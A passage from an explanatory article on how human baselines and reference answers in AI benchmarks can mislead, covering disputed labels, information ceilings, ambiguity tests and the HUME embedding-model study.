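The original 20% is a reasonable measure of how often generalists reach the right diagnosis when they work from memory and get through about five very hard cases an hour. That might be relevant to a remote clinic where the only doctor has nobody to call, although that doctor would have a textbook. We can infer little from it about how often a well-staffed hospital would reach the right diagnosis.

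### Reference answers that people reject

Each medical case came with a published diagnosis. But in many tests of social judgement, the reference answer is just a label somebody chose, and people who disagree with it are marked wrong.

To see how often this happens, Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as humour, morality and other people's beliefs. They collected 2,685 responses from 117 people recruited online, or about ten per item. Participants rated each answer option on a slider from 0 to 100 and rated their confidence separately. Their responses matched the reference answers 69.7% of the time on average, and the highest match was 88%, on simple ethical questions.

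The lowest score was 45%, on a benchmark called Social support, where the task is to tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones. The benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants gave it an average rating of 69.4, where 100 meant definitely supportive, and most of the ratings were above 50.

The 45% score is below chance, but it is too close to 50% to show that people are systematically wrong about support. If the benchmark received a ninth of the responses, the margin of error is about six points each way, which puts 50% within range. The small number of items adds further uncertainty.

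Even a score of 50% would be strange, though, because adults judge whether remarks are supportive every day and could hardly get by if they did no better than chance. When people score this badly at something so ordinary, the reference answers are more likely to be wrong than the people are. Carelessness could also explain the low score, but Ying and colleagues recruited everyone in the same way, and carelessness would have lowered the 88% on ethical questions too.

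Some disputed labels may still be correct. Whoever labelled the remark about the quotations may have seen the conversation it came from, which could have shown that it was a curt reply to someone asking for help. The participants would then have lacked information the label depends on.

The two-way labels also don't fit what many participants thought. Across the nine benchmarks, a large share of the ratings fell in the middle of the scale, and people were often highly confident in them. Someone can be sure that a remark is moderately supportive, but the benchmark has no label for that opinion.

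Ying and colleagues conclude that tests of human-like judgement should use people's actual responses as the standard, including how they are spread. They exempt subjects such as mathematics, where an answer can be right whatever people think. Without this exemption, a model that answered correctly when most people were wrong would be marked wrong.

A model that scored 90% on Social support would outscore humans, but it might only have learned the labellers' conventions, as with the shower-gel question in BoolQ.

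### Outcomes that are hard to foresee

A reference answer can be correct even when people can't work it out at the time they have to answer. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) studied such a task. The solver reads descriptions of two AI research ideas, such as two methods for getting round a model's safety training, and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. Someone has already run the experiments, so the prediction can be checked against the results.

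Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, to make predictions about 45 pairs of ideas. Most had published on their assigned topic. They averaged nine minutes per prediction. The majority vote of each topic's five experts was right on 22 of the pairs, or 48.9%.

With only 45 pairs, that score has a margin of error of about 15 points each way, so the experts' vote could be moderately better than chance or moderately worse. Wen and colleagues also made a baseline from the best-performing expert on each topic, whom they selected after seeing the results. It reached 60.0%, but some of that is luck, because the best of five guessers will usually score above 50%.

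The experts' agreement is informative too. Individual predictions matched the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a leading conference. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people flipping coins would match their own majority 68.75% of the time on average:

(2 × 100% + 10 × 80% + 20 × 60%) / 32 = 68.75%

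The weights are the numbers of ways, out of 32, that five coins can split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. Corrected for chance, the experts' agreement is (0.751 − 0.6875) / (1 − 0.6875), or about 0.2. The experts agreed slightly more than they would have by flipping coins, but whatever they had in common didn't help them pick winners.

Which idea will win is partly predictable, though these results alone might suggest otherwise. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, so the descriptions and the earlier literature must contain useful clues. On the experts' 45 pairs it scored 64.4%, which is seven pairs more than the majority vote and two more than the best experts. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time.

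Before this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and Wen and colleagues describe models in this condition as no better than random guessing. The scoring rule makes that hard to judge. The model saw every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and got credit only if it picked the winner both times. A model would score 25% if it guessed afresh each time, and 50% if it had a consistent but arbitrary favourite in each pair. The chance level is between these, depending on the model's consistency, so the untrained model may have had some ability that is not apparent from its score. The rule was also stricter for the model than for the experts, who made only one prediction per pair.

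The trained system might be using clues that have little to do with an idea's quality. Each pair of ideas came from a single paper, so a solver could look for the one the paper was promoting. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as a preference for more specialised ideas. Across the 289 they tested, the system's accuracy averaged 81.3% when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. The system seems to rely somewhat on such features without depending on any one of them, and Wen and colleagues accept that they can't rule out others.

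Their last test used 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. The system was right on 21, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the skill carries over to new work.

If it does carry over, even modest accuracy would be useful, because running the experiments is expensive. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models to make the same kind of prediction, in order to narrow down a list of ideas before anyone implements them. For that purpose, a predictor that is right 60% of the time is better than an expert who is right half the time, although both would look poor if 100% were the expected score.

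## How can a hard task be told from an ambiguous one?

People might score 33% on both a hard task and an ambiguous one, but better reasoning would raise their score only on the hard one. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem itself, so someone with enough skill and time could always get it right, even if people rarely do. But if a customer asks for a black backpack and the shop sells three, even a perfect solver would have to guess which one the customer has in mind unless they had more information.

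### The information ceiling

The *information ceiling* is the highest average score any solver could reach from the information available:

A* = E[max P(answer | information)]

P(answer | information) is the probability that an answer is correct, given what the solver has seen. A perfect solver picks the most likely answer, so max P is that solver's chance of being right. E averages this chance over everything a solver might see, weighted by how often each possibility occurs.

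If the three backpacks are equally likely, the ceiling is 33% for both people and models. The solver could ask whether the customer wants the first backpack. A third of the time the customer says yes, and the solver is certain. Otherwise the solver has a 50% chance of choosing correctly between the other two. Asking this question raises the ceiling to 1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 50%, or 67%. If each backpack is a different size, asking about size identifies the right one and raises the ceiling to 100%.

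Nobody can average above the ceiling in the long run, so a reliable human score shows that the ceiling is at least that high. The ceiling could be much higher, because people may not make full use of what they know. A human score of 48% is compatible with a ceiling of 50% or 100%.

### Two experiments with a known ceiling

Evaluators usually can't calculate the ceiling because they don't know the probabilities. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues designed a game with known probabilities, so they could calculate its ceiling (*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, 2026). The game has four buttons that show red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then says which button is biased. Some buttons are unavailable in some rounds.

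Before the first press, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. If the pressed button shows red, which happens 60% of the time (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5), it has a 37.5% chance of being the biased one. If it shows green, each of the other three has a 31.25% chance. The ceiling after one press is therefore 0.6 × 37.5% + 0.4 × 31.25%, or 35%.

Guiomar and colleagues calculated the ceiling for whole games by working backwards from the last round through every possible set of results. The ceiling is 41.7% with two rounds, 48.5% with three and 83.4% with 15, and averages 67.8% over all lengths. A score of 48% would therefore be almost perfect on three-round games but poor on 15-round games.

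Forty-six people each played 100 games in a live competition. They averaged about 61%, with individual scores ranging from about 37% to 77%. Guessing would average 25% and perfect play 67.8%, so people achieved about 84% of the possible improvement over guessing, (61 − 25) / (67.8 − 25). The top score of 77% is above the average for perfect play, but a perfect player would score at least that high over 100 games about 3% of the time, so luck is a plausible explanation with 46 players.

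A player can lose points by pressing unhelpful buttons or by misjudging the results. To separate the two, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have found the biased button from the results each player saw. The *sampling loss* is how far this figure falls below the ceiling, and the *inference loss* is how far the player's own score falls below this figure. People chose buttons well, with a sampling loss of only 1.5 points, but made imperfect use of the results, with an inference loss of 5.8 points.

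Eight language models set to reason at length had the opposite weakness, losing an average of 5.1 points to sampling and 2.9 to inference. Their overall scores were close to people's, so a reader couldn't have seen this difference from the scores alone. For a shop assistant, sampling means choosing what to ask, and inference means working out the product from the replies.

An older experiment, reported in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022), used a rougher version of the ceiling. The paper introduced AmbiBench, in which the solver labels sentences X or Y. Each sentence has two features that could determine the label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor place. Only one of the features determines the label, and the solver has to discover which. Ninety-six people each labelled 20 sentences and saw the correct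 label after every answer.

Tamkin and colleagues compared people and models with a "Bayesian oracle", which guesses until the examples rule out one of the two features and then always answers correctly. This gives the oracle the best possible score. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the people but considerably worse than the oracle.

The oracle scores slightly below the ceiling. A solver who knows that the duck sentence is an X can infer that "The bear is in the meadow" is also an X, whichever feature matters, but the oracle, as Tamkin and colleagues describe it, would guess. If the two features vary independently and are equally likely to matter, the ceiling on the nth sentence is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which averages 95% over 20 sentences. The oracle averages 92.5%.

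Both figures hold only if the solver knows which two features might matter. Participants didn't know this and could reasonably have considered other features, such as sentence length. Some of the gap between people and the oracle therefore comes from missing information rather than poor reasoning. Tamkin and colleagues also warn against claiming "superhuman performance", because their participants were a single sample of people and may have been tired or distracted.

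### Tests for tasks with an unknown ceiling

When the probabilities are unknown, an evaluator can change the conditions and see whether people's scores move, or look more closely at their answers.

| Test | Result that suggests difficulty | Result that suggests ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Add the missing information | Little change | Scores jump |
| Give people more time, or use experts | Scores rise | Little change |
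| Show people several candidate answers | They accept only one | They accept more than one |
| Compare different people's answers | Scattered answers | A steady split between a few answers |
| Ask the same people again | Their answers change | Each person is consistent, but people differ |
| Ask how confident people are | Low confidence | High confidence despite disagreement |

Each result has other possible explanations, so it is best to use several tests.

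#### Adding information, time or expertise

The most direct test of ambiguity is to add the missing information and see whether people's scores rise. In another AmbiBench experiment, people saw two sentences whose labels could be explained by either of two features, then a third sentence for which the two features gave opposite labels. When people weren't told which feature to use, they could expect to score at most 50% on average, and they generally scored about that. When the instructions named the feature, people scored 100% for five of the six features. They could do the task once they knew what it was, although fewer than ten people were tested on each feature.

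People scored 100% without being told the rule only when the label depended on whether the sentence contained a negation, such as "is not". Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people. This doesn't contradict the 50% ceiling, because assuming that negation matters helps only if the person who set the task chose it as the feature that matters. Someone who always makes that assumption will be wrong whenever the label depends instead on the other feature in those sentences, a proper noun.

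Tamkin and colleagues found the same problem in a more realistic setting. They showed a model two requests to create online storage for people with Japanese names, both placed in a data-centre region in Japan. When the next request was for someone with a non-Japanese name, the model sometimes chose Japan and sometimes another region. After one more example, with a name of the same origin as the new one, the model was right almost every time.

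If people score higher when given more information, that suggests the task was ambiguous only if a perfect solver could not have worked the information out. A hint will also raise scores on a hard mathematics problem, even when the problem is unambiguous.

A better test of difficulty is whether people improve with more time or expertise. In Microsoft's diagnostic study, physicians with reference materials did better than those without, which suggests that some of the failures came from lack of knowledge. In a three-round button game, more thinking could not raise a player's long-run average above 48.5%, but playing more rounds would.

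If scores don't rise, the task may be ambiguous, or the extra time may have been too short. A rise can also be misleading, because an expert may have extra information as well as extra skill. For example, an experienced shop assistant may know which backpack most customers mean.

#### Checking whether people recognise the answer

People often recognise an answer that they couldn't find, as with BrowseComp's obscure facts. But a test that asks people whether the reference answer is reasonable also needs to show them the alternatives, because a shop assistant would accept any of the three backpacks.

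*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people decided whether the first sentence in each pair made the second true, false or neither. They could choose more than one answer, and gave a reason for each. At least a month later, the same four people saw everyone's answers and reasons, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense.

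In one pair, the first sentence said a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said it could cost as much as $5. One person had answered "true", apparently after misreading cents as dollars, and rejected that answer when they saw it again. Two people had answered "neither", because you can't infer the highest price from a low one, and all four accepted their reasoning.

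Some of the disagreement was error. In 37.6% of the pairs, at least one answer was later rejected by everyone who had given it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when they removed the answers that people had rejected as their own mistakes, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only answers that most of the other judges accepted.

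But error didn't explain all of the disagreement. After people checked their own work, an average of 1.50 different answers per pair remained, and after checks by others, 1.28 remained. The sentence pairs came from a collection chosen because people had disagreed about them, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary test questions. Reading other people's reasons may also have persuaded some participants to change their minds, in which case the test measured persuasion as well as recognition.

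#### Looking at how people disagree

Low agreement among annotators, the people who label the data, isn't enough alone to show whether a task is hard or ambiguous. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that low agreement may come from an ambiguous task, several valid interpretations or inconsistent annotators.

The pattern of disagreement is more useful. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels for political text in Setswana. In every batch, annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, which makes sense because criticism in these texts is often indirect. In later batches, kappa, a measure of agreement, fell because annotators confused all the labels more often. The study attributes this to scheduling and to people labelling without much thought. A steady confusion between two labels suggests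 ambiguity, while a general rise in confusion suggests a problem with how the labelling was done.

Higher agreement isn't always an improvement. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) studied people labelling events in videos, some of whom started from labels suggested by AI. These suggestions may remove arbitrary differences in where people mark an event's start, but they may also keep people from a different interpretation they would have reached alone.

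Asking the same people again separates stable differences from noise. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later rated some of them again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Different people's overall ratings had a correlation of only 0.467, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This disagreement probably came from different standards rather than carelessness, because careless people would also have disagreed with themselves.

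An answer that changes on a retest is harder to interpret. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of two people who judge whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is offensive. Both change their minds on the second attempt because the answer depends on context they don't have. Tiredness would produce the same result. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) points out that retesting can add to the problem, because longer sessions make people more careless and easier to distract.

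#### Estimating the ceiling from people's answers

With enough answers to each question, evaluators can try to measure ambiguity. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama develop a method for questions with two options in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025), building on *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022). If 70% of people answer yes to a question and 30% answer no, the method assumes that yes is the best guess and has a 30% chance of being wrong. Averaging the smaller share across all the questions gives an estimate of the lowest possible error rate, which is one minus the information ceiling.

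The method needs many answers per question. If people are evenly split on a question and only three of them answer it, the less common answer will get 25% of the responses on average instead of 50%, so the question will look clearer than it is. With about 50 answers per question, this error can be negligible. Ushio and colleagues show that it is less than 0.3 percentage points for a two-category version of CIFAR-10, a set of small images.

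A more serious problem is that people's uncertainty may come from difficulty rather than ambiguity. The original CIFAR-10 labels came largely from searches for full-size pictures, which the researchers then shrank to 32 × 32 pixels. When other researchers later asked about 50 people to label each shrunken image, the answers implied a minimum error rate higher than the rate an image-recognition model had already achieved. The tiny pictures were hard for people to make out, and the method had counted this difficulty as ambiguity.

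People's stated confidence isn't enough to tell a hard task from an ambiguous one. Suppose half of the correct answers in a test are yes, and someone says they are 50% sure of yes on every question. Their confidence is perfectly calibrated, because yes is right half the time, but it implies an accuracy ceiling of 50% even if every question has an obvious answer. Ushio and colleagues show that a standard correction to the confidence figures can fix the estimated ceiling, as long as people's confidence ranks the questions correctly.

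### Reading accuracy and agreement together

Accuracy and agreement are often the only figures available. The table shows what each combination could mean.

| | High agreement | Low agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy | The task is clear and people can do it | Several answers count as correct, or kappa is low because one answer dominates |
| Low accuracy | People share a mistake, the reference answers are wrong, or the evidence is misleading | People are guessing at a hard task, or are split over an ambiguous one |

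When each question has a single correct answer, two people with high accuracy must also have high raw agreement, but their kappa can still be low. If each is right on 90% of questions, they must agree on at least 80% of them. Suppose the correct answer is "no" on 90% of questions, and each person is right 90% of the time whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", with independent mistakes. They agree on 82% of the questions. Because both say "no" so often, we would expect about 70% agreement by chance, so kappa is only about 0.39.

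When people agree with each other but score low, that is a reason to check the reference answers. In the word-meaning question about "picture", for example, the majority disagreed with the benchmark. But the same pattern can also occur when the reference answers are right and everyone reasons well, if the task itself limits how accurate anyone can be. In the three-round button game, perfect players who saw the same results would choose the same button, except in ties, and would still be wrong more than half the time.

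When accuracy and agreement are both low, these two figures can't tell difficulty from ambiguity, and the evaluator needs the other tests.

### When disagreement is legitimate

All of this assumes that each question has one correct answer, even if people can't find it. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that many questions about language have more than one. Two attentive people can disagree about whether a comment is toxic without either making a mistake. Plank calls this *human label variation* and avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the two views can't both be right. Taking a majority vote marks the minority wrong, and dropping the contested questions throws away information about how people see them.

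One remedy is to score a model against the whole distribution of human answers. Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic. One model gives "toxic" a probability of 60% and another gives it 99%. Both choose "toxic", so they are equally accurate, but the first is much closer to the human answers. A measure called cross-entropy reflects this:

−Σ p log q

For each answer, p is the share of people who chose it and q is the model's probability. With natural logarithms, the first model scores 0.67 and the second 1.85, and lower is better. Kullback–Leibler divergence subtracts the lowest score possible given how people split, which is 0.67 here, so a perfect match scores 0. Plank describes other measures, including a correlation that tests whether a model is uncertain about the same questions that divide people.

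Comparing a model's answers with the human distribution requires many more human answers. With ten people per question, a share of 60% has a margin of error of about 30 points each way. The distribution also includes people's mistakes, so a model could get credit for misreading cents as dollars as often as people do. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from legitimate variation is an unsolved problem. The checks by Weber-Genzel and colleagues help but take a lot of time.

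Chew and colleagues propose choosing a scoring method for a task by finding out why people disagree. If certain questions confuse everyone, it is reasonable to assume a single correct answer, and clearer questions or instructions should help. If people differ from each other in consistent ways, it makes more sense to score against the distribution of answers or against the answers of particular groups.

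Chew and colleagues tried this on the sentence pairs from *VariErr NLI*. By the consensus standard, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous pairs. But people were somewhat less likely to reject their own answers on those pairs than on others, which suggests they had interpreted the sentences differently and stood by their interpretations. The ninefold figure is less impressive than it looks, because Chew and colleagues used the same answers to identify the ambiguous pairs.

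Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretations describe this task better than a single truth does. The evidence is fairly weak, because there were only four judges and the differences between sentence pairs were nearly as large as those between judges. Some of the differences between judges may also have arisen because some were stricter than others. Chew and colleagues accept that consistent disagreement can arise because some people know more than others, or because some share a bad habit.

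Even when people disagree reasonably, a model may need to do more than match the distribution of their answers. If shop assistants split evenly between the three backpacks, a model that gives each a probability of one third matches them perfectly. But the customer wants a particular backpack, so unless the model asks which one, it will bring the wrong one two times out of three.

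## Why can a model outscore people where people disagree about the answer?

Many benchmarks have several annotators label each item and, when they disagree, use the most common label as the reference answer. A model can outscore individual people on such a benchmark just by learning to predict that label.

Suppose 70% of people read a message as sarcastic and 30% read it as sincere, and the reference answer is the majority vote of five annotators. The vote comes out as "sarcastic" whenever at least three of the five read it that way:

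10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

A model that always gives the common reading of such messages therefore matches the reference answer about 84% of the time. A randomly chosen person matches it when the person and the reference answer both give the common reading or both give the other one, which happens 0.7 × 0.837 + 0.3 × 0.163, or 63%, of the time. The model outscores individual people by 20 points without understanding any message better than they do, because it in effect predicts the majority's reading while each person reports their own.

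If p is the share of people with the common reading and m is the chance that the vote picks that reading, the model's lead is (1 − p)(2m − 1). The lead is zero when everyone agrees or when people split evenly. It peaks at about 20 points when p is a little over 70%, which means a sizeable minority disagrees with the rest.

A group of people can also close the gap by voting. A new panel of five would match the original panel 73% of the time (0.837² + 0.163²), and a very large panel would match it 84% of the time, the same rate as the model.

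### A human baseline for embedding models

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) argues that something like this explains many superhuman scores of embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines can use these lists to find documents that match a query. The standard test for these models, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), had no human baselines, so El Assadi and colleagues measured human performance on 16 of its datasets. These make 26 tasks in all, because a few of the datasets cover several languages.

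People did four kinds of task: choosing a label for a text, sorting texts into groups, marking which documents were relevant to a query (called *reranking*), and rating how similar two sentences were. Each task had 20 to 50 items. Two people did each English task, and one person did each task in Arabic, Danish, Norwegian or Russian. They worked independently and didn't see the reference answers. Thirteen embedding models did the same items.

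People averaged 77.6%, lower than three of the models. The best model, Jasper, averaged 80.1%. People beat every model on four tasks, none of them in English. On Arabic sentiment, for example, the annotator scored 95.0% and the best model scored 77.5%.

The table shows some of the English results. The agreement figures are kappa for labels, a rank correlation for reranking, and the adjusted Rand index for grouping, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

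| Task | Agreement | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling emotions | 0.39 | 45.8 | 75.4 |
| Labelling sentiment | 0.24 | 77.5 | 95.5 |
| Labelling toxic comments | 0.55 | 73.3 | 86.7 |
| Grouping arXiv papers | 0.00 | 49.2 | 84.6 |
| Grouping texts about cities | 0.91 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Reranking news (News21) | 0.85 | 92.7 | 100.0 |

Emotions and arXiv papers are the only two tasks on which people scored below 50, and they account for almost all of Jasper's overall lead. Without them, Jasper and the people would both average about 80.2%. The overall ranking therefore depends on whether these two datasets are sound, though it would be unfair to drop them just because people did badly.

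In the emotion task, people chose one of six emotions for a short text, and they agreed with each other on 52.1% of the texts. El Assadi and colleagues give the example of someone who feels like "such a noob" when customers tell dull jokes, which could be sadness or anger. Their detailed results put the best model at 75.4%, well above the human score's margin of error, which runs from 33% to 60%. Their discussion gives the best model's score as 87.1%, but that is Jasper's average over four English labelling tasks.

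In the arXiv task, people sorted 30 research papers by topic, and the two resulting groupings agreed no more than expected by chance. For instance, a paper about learning from sound and video together could go under computer vision, audio processing or machine learning.

El Assadi and colleagues conclude that models score well on these tasks by reproducing consistent labelling patterns, and that a low human score often means the task needs better design. They want leaderboards to report human agreement beside model scores. If kappa is below 0.4, or the correlation between annotators is below 0.6, they recommend specifying the task better or dropping the dataset. They also accept that some disagreement is natural variation, which future benchmarks could preserve instead of reducing it to a single label.

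### Where the emotion labels came from

The emotion labels come from hashtags, not votes, although El Assadi and colleagues describe them as "arbitrary majority label patterns". For *CARER*, the paper behind the dataset, Saravia, Liu and colleagues (2018) collected English tweets using 339 hashtags, which they had sorted into eight emotions. They labelled each tweet with the emotion of its last hashtag, so a tweet ending in #depressed counted as sadness and one ending in #strange counted as surprise. They then replaced the hashtags with a placeholder so that a model couldn't get the label directly from them.

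If writers tag their tweets honestly, the tags are better evidence of what they felt than a stranger's guess. A model that had seen enough tweets might learn how people write when they are angry, including signs that most readers overlook. It would then outscore readers because it was better at recognizing what writers felt, even though the readers disagreed with each other.

But the public version of the dataset gives reason to doubt that this is what happened. *Large Language Models on Fine-grained Emotion Detection Dataset with Data Augmentation* (2024) lists its six emotions as anger, fear, joy, love, sadness and surprise. Love wasn't one of the original eight, so the public labels can't all come directly from the scheme in the 2018 paper. In the rows shown on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, the label often seems to depend on a single word. The text "i didnt feel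 humiliated" is labeled sadness. A text in which someone feels "greedy" is labeled anger, and one in which someone feels "nostalgic" about a fireplace is labeled love.

Some of the odd labels that El Assadi and colleagues found fit the same pattern. "I feel shame in a strange way" is labelled surprise. A complaint by someone who feels "cheated" because they are "supporting the family" while their partner plays games is labelled joy, perhaps because of the word "supporting". A model could do well on such items by learning which words go with which labels, while a person who answered from the meaning of the whole sentence would be marked wrong.

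These are only a few examples, some chosen because they looked wrong. Results on the full test set are stronger evidence that the labels follow a rule. *NV-Embed* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2024) reports that NVIDIA's embedding model of the same name scored 93.4% on it. That would be impossible if each label were the choice of a typical reader and readers disagreed as much as the two annotators did. Let p be the share of readers who choose the most common emotion for a text. Two readers both choose that emotion p² of the time, so they agree at least that often. If they agree on 52.1% of texts, p averages at most √0.521, or 72%, and no model could match one reader's choices more often than that. Allowing for the small number of texts raises the limit to about 81%.

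The labels must be much more predictable than readers' opinions. Somebody who knew how the labels worked could score at least 93%, so the task isn't hopelessly ambiguous. The annotators didn't know the labelling convention, and we can't tell from the score alone whether that convention reflects what writers felt or just which words they used.

### Where the arXiv categories came from

The reference answers in the arXiv task also come from writers. Authors who submit a paper to arXiv, a server for research papers, choose its subject category, and El Assadi and colleagues describe the reference groups as derived from these categories. The category shows roughly which researchers the authors expect to read the paper. A model that predicts the category has learned something true about how research fields divide up, but it may be no better than a person at understanding the paper.

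A specialist would also know much of this. The 30 papers included work on dengue fever, wireless communication and the numerical treatment of random systems. The annotators were experienced in natural language processing, and El Assadi and colleagues accept that experts would probably do better on technical tasks. The annotators may therefore have disagreed partly because the papers were difficult, which more knowledge could have overcome, and partly because they didn't know whether to sort by method or by application.

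The two annotators also had to decide how many groups to make, whereas the standard MTEB procedure gives the grouping algorithm this number. The choice matters because the score, called V-measure, isn't corrected for chance. It is the harmonic mean of two figures, which measure how far each group contains a single category and how far each category stays in a single group. Suppose the 30 papers came from ten categories of three papers each. Someone who put every paper in its own group would get 100% on the first figure and log 10 / log 30, or 68%, on the second. Their V-measure would be 81%, not far below the best model's 84.6%.

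That person's adjusted Rand index with any other grouping would be zero. An index near zero could therefore mean that one annotator made many small groups and the other a few large ones, rather than that they disagreed about the papers' topics. The annotators' individual V-measures, 35.3% and 63.2%, are so far apart that their average describes neither annotator well.

### What the leading models had learned from

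Jasper had the best score on emotions and a related model, Stella, had the best score on arXiv papers. Both learned from NV-Embed.

Lee and colleagues trained NV-Embed on many public datasets, including the training portion of the emotion dataset and a collection of arXiv papers with their categories. They adjusted the model so that a text's embedding became more similar to that of another text with the same label and less similar to those of several texts with different labels. They removed training texts that matched or closely resembled the test items, so NV-Embed had probably not memorised the answers, but it had seen many examples of how each dataset assigns its labels. *QZhou-Embedding Technical Report* (2025) describes using labels in the same way to train a newer model.

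Jasper acquired this knowledge through distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of others (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Jasper and Stella*). Its teachers were NV-Embed-v2 and Stella. Kardos, in *Training Data and Distillation*, asked Stella's developer on behalf of MTEB how Stella had been trained. The developer replied that Stella had learned from NV-Embed-v1 and gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, using unlabeled texts. Jasper and Stella did not need training on emotion labels, because they learned to copy embeddings that those labels had already shaped.

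Stella started out as gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct, which El Assadi and colleagues also tested. This allows a rough before-and-after comparison:

| Model | Emotions | arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 56.2 | 70.8 |
| Stella, after distillation | 71.9 | 84.6 |
| People | 45.8 | 49.2 |

Some of the improvement may have come from the second teacher rather than from NV-Embed's training. Still, no model apart from Jasper and Stella scored above 56.2% on emotions, and seven of the thirteen scored below the people. Exposure to the labels seems to explain most of the large lead on that task. It explains less of the lead on arXiv papers, where e5-mistral-7b-instruct, which wasn't distilled from NV-Embed, scored 77.2%.

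An embedding model outputs only numbers, so before testing, the MTEB procedure fits a simple classifier to the model's embeddings of some labelled examples. Even a model that was never trained on a dataset therefore benefits from some of its labels. The human annotators worked from written instructions based on the original papers' descriptions of each task.

El Assadi and colleagues also tested nine general-purpose language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old. These models had to work from the same instructions as the people. On emotions, all nine scored below the people, between 29.2% and 43.1%. Jasper's lead over the annotators therefore doesn't seem to come from reading ability, which is good evidence that it came from learning the labels.

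The same nine models provide a counterexample. On English sentiment, the two people's labels had a kappa of only 0.24, the lowest of the four English labelling tasks, and people scored 77.5%. The models scored between 93% and 100% on the same 40 texts, and GPT-5 matched every reference answer. Unless all nine had memorised the dataset, the texts must contain enough evidence for the reference answers, and the two people must have missed it or interpreted their instructions differently. In that case, the models scored higher because they did a clear task better, even though the people often disagreed.

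### Leads where people agree

Models also outscored people on reranking, where people agreed fairly well, with correlations between annotators of 0.64 to 0.85 across the four English datasets. People averaged 87.2% and the best model 96.4%. El Assadi and colleagues consider these tasks reliable. Disagreement about relevance can't explain much of the gap on News21, where agreement was highest.

The answer format may explain part of the model's advantage. The score is higher when relevant documents rank above irrelevant ones. Annotators could only mark each document as relevant or not, which leaves ties, whereas an embedding model gives every document its own similarity score. Suppose one document is relevant to a query, and an annotator marks that document and one other. If the scorer breaks the tie at random, the relevant document comes first half the time, for a score of 100%, and second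 half the time, for 50%, so the annotator averages 75%. A model that rates the relevant document even slightly above the other gets 100%.

Within each of the four kinds of task, the best model's lead tended to be larger where people agreed less, as El Assadi and colleagues suggest. But there were only four English datasets of each kind, and the pattern is partly arithmetic, because two people who disagree can't both match the reference answer, whatever the cause of their disagreement.

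### How far to trust the thresholds

Only three people were tested, all co-authors of the paper. They were men aged 20 to 35 who worked in natural language processing and had no special training for the tasks. They may have had opinions about which datasets were bad, but they did not see the reference answers, which would have limited the effect on their scores.

The thresholds are hard to apply with so few people and items. The kappa of 0.39 for emotions comes from 48 texts and has a margin of error of about 0.18 each way. Kappa for labelling the sentiment of tweets was 0.41, with a similar margin. Only the second dataset meets the cut-off of 0.4, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

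The cut-offs would also lead to odd decisions. English sentiment would fail, although the language models' results suggest that its labels are sound. STSBenchmark, a set of sentence pairs to rate for similarity, would fail with a correlation of 0.58, yet El Assadi and colleagues list it among their examples of reliable tasks. They also list a Russian similarity dataset among the low-agreement tasks, but it has no agreement figure because only one person annotated it. Their better evidence against that dataset is that its reference answers treat some pairs as identical in meaning when one text contains substantial extra information.

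Some of the human scores are puzzling too. On tweet sentiment, the two annotators agreed on 62.2% of items. Even if they were both right every time they agreed, and one of them was right every time they disagreed, they would average only 81.1%, but the reported human score is 84.4%. Either one of these figures is wrong or the score isn't the two annotators' average.

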